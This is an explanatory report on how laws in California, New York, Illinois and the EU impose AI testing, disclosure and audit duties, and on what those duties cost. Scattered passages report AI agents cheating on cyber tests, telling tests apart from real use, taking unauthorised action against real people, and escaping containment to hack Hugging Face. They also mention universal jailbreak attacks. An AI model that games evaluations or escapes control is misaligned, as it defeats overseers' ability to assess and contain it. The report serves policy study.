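# Mandatory Testing, Development Limits and Use Restrictions for Advanced AI: What They Require, What They Cost and Who Pays

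## The three kinds of rule and the costs they create

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, images and other data and can write, produce software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable are called frontier models. Few companies can afford to build one, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of what these models do well can also be misused. A model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to someone who wants a weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can find them for a thief as well as for the owner.

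Governments have passed or proposed three main kinds of rule. A pre-deployment test is a check that a developer must carry out, or let someone else carry out, before releasing a model. For example, a law might require a company to test whether its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A development limit stops, delays or caps the training of a model, or the running of it inside the company. The simplest example is a fixed limit on the computation used for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international AI agreements, lists four that would set such a limit, although the highest is a thousand times the lowest. A use restriction governs what people may do with a model, or who may use it. For example, a law might forbid employers to let a model reject job applicants on its own.

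Testing rules also differ in what happens after the test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval, which is how most countries handle new medicines. A government can also require the tests, or a report of the results, and let the developer decide whether to go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main cost comes from the experiments before the decision rather than from the veto itself, though they add that a veto gives firms a reason to run more experiments than they otherwise would.

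### Who has to comply

Lawmakers rarely want to cover every developer, so they apply a rule only above a coverage threshold, which can be a level of training compute, revenue or spending. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual compute thresholds are 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) and 10^26 FLOP (ten times as many).

Compute is a practical measure. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure. Using compute also limits the burden, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and they do so once or twice a year, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

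Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, though, and it is becoming less accurate. Better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The number of operations also doesn't show how many people will use the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and the computing power a model uses when it runs both matter more than they did. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to running a model. It lists four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, or using more computing power on each answer. Both *Beyond Training* and the California report treat the threshold as an easy first filter, useful mainly for picking out who deserves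 a closer look.

### Inside a capability test

A capability test is a structured attempt to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large developers), describes how companies run these tests.

Testing starts with staff and specialists, such as virologists, working out how an attack might realistically happen: who the attacker is, what they already know, and where such attempts get stuck. They focus mostly on these sticking points, which the guide calls bottlenecks, because a model that doesn't help anyone get past them adds little danger.

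Next the developer decides in advance how much help is too much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the research organisation METR, collects the published policies of twelve companies. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers have to turn that description into something they can measure, and one common method is to compare results with those of human experts. If a novice using the model still does far worse than a PhD-level virologist on the key tasks, testers take that as evidence that those tasks are still a bottleneck.

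Testers then measure the model, and the effort varies widely by method. The least demanding method compares the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe, using standard question sets, and takes days. When the new model is too strong for that comparison to be reassuring, testers probe the bottleneck skills directly, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the groups' success rates. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that every model needs one.

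Whichever method they choose, testers have to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will. Commercial models refuse dangerous requests, but attackers find ways round the refusals, so testers often work on a copy with the refusals weakened and give it good tools and carefully written instructions. Sometimes they also give the copy extra training in the dangerous subject.

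Testers also have to let the model run for long enough. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute varied the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. For current frontier models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated length of cyber tasks they could reliably finish from about two hours of human work to 14. If the score is still rising when testers stop, it understates what the model can do by an unknown amount.

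Models can also make test results unreliable. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

If the model stays clearly below the threshold, testing for that threat can end there. If it crosses the threshold, or testers cannot rule that out, they move on to the safeguards. They removed these protections in the capability test to see what the model could do, but now they leave them in place and try to get past them. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work (mostly by having people attack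 them), plans regular retests, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing each safeguard alone to find weak ones, then testing them all together, because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination.

A model with dangerous capabilities can still be safe enough to sell if its safeguards hold, but only while the developer controls access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users can remove the safeguards much more easily and nobody can recall the model. Judging whether such a model is safe therefore depends almost entirely on the results of its capability tests. Safeguards can also become less effective over time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated attack on the best defended systems that produces universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's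 protections across many requests.

After testing, someone has to decide whether to proceed. Company policies typically apply two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The first concerns dangerous ability, and the second concerns whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. Some developers give the decision to people outside the testing team so that testers aren't under pressure to meet a launch date. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but a testing law makes some of the same steps compulsory.

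### Which rule can reach which harm

The harms behind these laws come in four groups, and a lot depends on when each can happen.

Pre-deployment tests are best suited to the risk that a model will help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An attacker with few resources usually gets access to a model only after wide release, so a test shortly before release is early enough. Such tests have already changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A ban on the use itself adds little, since a further offence is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Rules about who gets access can do more. Testing before release does not protect against theft during training. A well-resourced state could steal a model's weights at that stage, and only security measures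 or a development limit would come early enough.

Cyberattack follows the same timetable, but the trade-off is harder because defenders want the same skill as attackers. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will gain more. A test can measure how good a model is at breaking into computers, but not whether the world is better off with the model. This makes restricting who may use the skill more attractive here than a flat ban. Under such a restriction, security teams that pass a background check get the full model, and everyone else gets a weaker one.

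Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It can happen before release. The Frontier Model Forum singles out models that act autonomously or deceive their testers as possible dangers even before deployment. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but it arose from testing, without any customer's involvement. A rule that begins at release misses such cases. Development limits can cover them, and so can tests during training if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Use restrictions do little to prevent this harm, because the model is doing things that nobody chose to use it for.

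Everyday harms are discrimination, loss of privacy and bad advice, and they depend on where a model is used. The same model might be harmless as a writing aid but unfair when judging loan applications, and its developer may never learn that a bank uses it that way. Bengio and colleagues note that use across so many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. Testers can still measure some of these problems, such as how often a model invents facts. Use restrictions suit these harms much better, because lawmakers can write them for the hiring office or clinic where the harm happens. A ceiling on training compute would hardly help, since a small, cheap model can also discriminate. Company safety policies mostly leave these harms out; of the twelve that METR compared, only NVIDIA's and Cohere's list discrimination.

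### Counting the cost

Some costs are fixed: a written safety policy, a compliance lawyer, a secure place to run tests. A developer pays them once or every year, whatever its size. Other costs return with each model, above all the experts' time and the computing power for its tests. Delay costs money when a finished model earns nothing while it waits. Forgone uses are the worthwhile things people would have done with a model if the rule had allowed them, and this loss falls largely on customers. Put together:

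Total cost = fixed cost + (number of models × cost per model) + (days of delay × value of a day) + value of forbidden uses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing law imposes a fixed cost of $2 million, tests cost $1 million per model, and the law delays releases by a total of ten days a year. The cost to a large developer with two models and $1 million of income at stake per day is 2 + 2 + 10 = $14 million, mostly from delay. The cost to a small developer with one model and $5,000 a day at stake is about $3.05 million, roughly two thirds of it fixed. The two developers will therefore object to different parts of the same law, and both will have reasonable objections. A use restriction mostly adds to the last term, the income lost. So does a development limit that prevents a model altogether, since it forbids every use the model would have had. The formula leaves out the harm that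 a rule prevents, which should be weighed against these costs.

An estimate of a rule's cost should include only the costs that the rule adds. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), its manual for assessing new laws, measures costs against business as usual. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2024), the Australian government's equivalent, gives the example of a law requiring airports to put up a perimeter fence, which may add no burden if airports normally have fences anyway. Many frontier developers already test for weapons and cyber risks, so they would pay a large part of their testing costs without any law.

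Delay likewise counts as a cost only when the rule causes it. In another of the Australian examples, a firm waits six months for approval but would not have been ready to sell for the first four, so only two months count. A developer that tests its model while other staff finish the product may lose little or no time.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same people and machines. It has no separate term in the formula because it is a way of pricing the other terms. When a developer takes an hour of chip time away from training its next model, the cost is whatever that hour was worth to the training, which may be well above the rental price. The Office of Impact Analysis leaves opportunity costs out of its calculation unless they come from delay, while the European Commission lists them among the indirect costs of a rule, so two honest estimates of the same law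 can differ widely.

This is also why a very rich company can run short of compliance resources, meaning the staff time, money, computing power, outside testers and regulators' attention that a rule uses up. Money is the easiest of these to find. Few specialists know both virology and AI testing, and offering higher salaries doesn't produce more of them within a month. Testers need something very close to the final model, which may exist only shortly before launch. They also need help from the engineers who know the model best, who are busy finishing it. Computing power is limited too. The AI Security Institute estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's, so the tests that reveal most about a strong model use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. A rival that tests less may release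 first and take the market. No developer can buy more of a regulator's attention, so if several companies submit models in the same month, even the richest has to wait in the queue.

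## California's vetoed testing bill and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made the largest developers test their models and hold back any that were too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have since enacted laws on similar catastrophic risks from frontier models, but these mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it.

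### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute figure every year, while the cost figure would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a model could therefore have passed the compute threshold but fallen outside the bill because its training cost too little.

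The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

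The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, including by well-resourced attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its testing procedure, how the tests dealt with later changes to the model, and when it would shut the model down. It would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request.

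Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place. Above all, it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or used one inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. The limit on internal use would have covered some dangers that arise before release.

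The bill left the decision to launch with the developer, and the Attorney General could sue afterwards. Because no official had to agree first, this was not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. The bill set no numerical threshold for an "unreasonable" risk. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the danger. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have followed its own protocol fully and still have broken the law.

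From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The largest penalties would have applied to breaches that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first breach, and 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first breach and $60 million for each later one.

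SB 1047 had separate rules for fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training, often for a special purpose. Someone who fine-tuned another developer's model would have taken on a developer's duties only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $200,000 adapting a model for lawyers would have had none of these duties. The original developer's testing procedure would still have had to cover the risks of other people fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards.

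### The objections and the veto

Developers who publish their weights objected to this because they cannot control what others do with a model after its release, and they feared being held responsible for other people's changes. Start-ups objected mostly as users of these models. Few would ever spend $100 million on a training run, but many build products on models that larger companies give away, and they would lose out if those companies stopped. Academics had a similar worry, since they need a model's weights to study how it works. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global centre of the industry. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual.

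Some of these objections had less force against the final text. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers did not have to recall published weights. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, lawmakers gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models before a committee vote. The final bill reserved one of the board's seats for the open-source community.

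The ban on release was a problem for open models, though, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights. If tests showed that a model could give serious help with a weapon, its developer could hardly have called the risk of publishing it reasonable. Models without such abilities would not have had this problem. How much the bill would have hurt start-ups and universities therefore depended on how soon open models gained them, which nobody knew in 2024.

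Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards and policies mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the paperwork requirements, but the bill's ban on unreasonable risk went much further.

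In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave different reasons from those of the business groups. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where people used the model or whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

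The complaint about size is partly valid because compute is a limited measure. But it is a reason to cover more models, while most of the bill's opponents wanted a lighter burden. The point about where people use a model suits everyday harms such as discrimination, but a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous however its developer markets it. A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold, so the threshold alone can't have been why he vetoed SB 1047.

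### What California passed instead

According to a California Legislature analysis, Newsom convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI after the veto. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, based on the group's recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies know most about their own models, the state trusts them to design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to check. The bill is also partly meant to produce evidence for later laws.

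Late amendments weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would cover, supported it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026.

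*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates' revenue. The law sets no minimum training cost. It covers a company that adapts someone else's model only if the company's own computing exceeds the threshold.

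SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its review before release or extensive internal use, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe any tests. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

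Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. A smaller developer's report is short and covers matters such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also has to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

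All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers are liable.

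### New York's rewrite and Illinois's audits

New York came closer than California to keeping a testing requirement. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a testing procedure that covered misuse, modification and escape from the developer's control, according to the New York State Senate's text. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the bill's ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, similar to the one in SB 1047. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

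Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

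The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removes the testing duty and the ban, and copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. It is stricter in a few places, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a maximum penalty that rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, a large developer must register with the office by filing a statement that names its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office doesn't judge the model as part of this registration. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes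 that the final version also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois revived the audit requirement and became the first state to enact one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The registration and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* traces part of the audit clause to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Amendments clarified who could act as auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets.

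The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

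Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor, though, verifies compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reports. It can check that a developer ran a test promised in its framework, but a developer that promises very little can pass the audit by doing very little. SB 1047 had a similar audit clause, but its auditor would have checked compliance with a section that also contained the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonable risk.

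| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Coverage threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
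| Condition for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report and follow own framework | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

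Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. A developer can probably use one framework in all three states, because the definitions and the ten topics match. It will still have to pay two sets of registration fees, meet different deadlines and undergo one audit.

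### From a duty of care to a published plan

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous virus, and that the model's safeguards usually work. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, knowing that a court might later disagree. Under SB 53, whether it can release the model depends on its own framework. If the framework prohibits release in this case, releasing the model is a violation. If the framework leaves the decision to senior management and they approve, the release is lawful once the developer has published its summaries honestly.

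The later laws therefore require testing only indirectly. A developer must run the tests it has committed to in writing, but it chooses those tests. This makes the laws much cheaper to obey. Legislators in California and New York noted in their findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the added cost is mainly legal review, reports, registration and, in Illinois, the audit.

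Under disclosure laws, a company that quietly drops a promised test now risks a penalty, and staff who report it have legal protection. Competitors, researchers and journalists can also compare companies' frameworks. But because a company is liable only for what it has promised, it has a reason to promise less or to word its promises loosely. A general duty of care would not reward vague drafting, but a developer couldn't know in advance exactly how much testing a court would consider enough.

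### The harms the laws name

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

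The oversight condition leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it breaks into a power grid, the model has meaningful human oversight, so the cyberattack clause doesn't seem to apply. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if it did enough damage, because the bill included models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Its damage threshold was also half as high.

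The three laws also leave out discrimination, loss of privacy, deepfakes, bad advice and harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, unless one of these leads to a catastrophe of the listed kinds. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage under any of them.

### The first disputes under SB 53

The best-documented allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required models in that category to have special safeguards against deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and accused OpenAI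 of releasing this one without them.

OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that its tests had found no such autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. The dispute was largely over what OpenAI's own framework meant, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have considered directly whether the release was too dangerous.

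A second case exposed a gap in incident reporting. Pho reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has become real. An incident without such harm is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe by doing so.

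SB 1047 would have set a lower bar, requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might well have met that test, although OpenAI could have disputed that it increased the risk. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

California may tighten SB 53 through AB 1, which legislators introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office would have to enforce the new duties, is a co-sponsor. Congress could still override such state rules, and a draft federal bill would do so for three years, according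 to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

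## The European Union's AI Act

The three American state laws let a developer choose its own tests. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires testing of the most capable models. It also requires separate checks on AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, however small the model inside them. The companies that pay for the testing are mostly not the ones that pay for the checks, but people often quote a cost estimate for one as if it covered the other.

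The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained program, such as GPT-5, and a system is a product built with it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The "provider" is the company that puts either on the European market under its own name, wherever it is based. Apart from a list of banned practices, most of the Act's burden falls on providers.

### Duties on general-purpose models

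The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises models through its AI Office. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. This threshold is low, roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset.

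The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These rules don't require the provider of an ordinary model to test it for dangerous capabilities.

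The Act makes testing compulsory for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable or influential. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up whose model crosses the threshold has the same testing duties as Google.

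The Act also covers a wider range of harms, including serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used to train it. The extra duties apply from when the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, they stop from the day it tells the provider.

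The extra duties cover four areas:

- **Evaluation:** the provider must test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harm.
- **Risk reduction:** it must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.
- **Incidents:** it must report serious ones to the AI Office without undue delay.
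- **Security:** it must protect both the model and the hardware that holds it.

As under SB 1047, the provider does not need official permission to release the model. The duties can apply even without a public release. In the Commission's view, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The duties might not apply to a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

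### From legal duty to test plan

The Code of Practice gives engineers specific steps for meeting broad requirements such as the use of "state-of-the-art tools". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and it is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

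A template that METR wrote for companies using the Code covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the American state laws don't name as a catastrophic risk. Its steps are much the same as those in the companies' own safety policies. The updated template from METR (2025) also has the company estimate when its models will reach higher levels of risk, and monitor them after release.

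So far this resembles the framework that California requires, but the two differ more in how good the tests must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) expects signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, and to evaluate throughout a model's life. To draw out a model's best performance, testers must match the skills and resources of likely attackers and guard against the model deceiving them, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This work requires chips and specialists, and its cost is likely to rise as testing methods improve, because the standard follows the state of the art.

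The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators should have access to, for example, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, where the auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan.

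A provider can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, so it doesn't have to repeat the full evaluation for every minor update. The second is when it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. This second exception is sensible when there are few evaluators, but it makes the requirement weakest when many companies want evaluators at once.

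The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were deeply harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

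A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still test its models. Meta, which refused, has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. This leaves it freer to choose its methods but probably means more work for its lawyers. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

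### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. The AI Office promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion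 in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company that refuses a request for information can also face a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Office intends to talk to providers before using its formal powers. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office's staff discuss a provider's methods with the provider, as "a first tool of choice". It says these dialogues will continue and may intensify, and that formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Early fines would therefore be surprising. This approach also makes the law's effect hard to judge from outside, because a company may add a test after a private meeting without any public decision recording it.

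### Checks on high-risk systems

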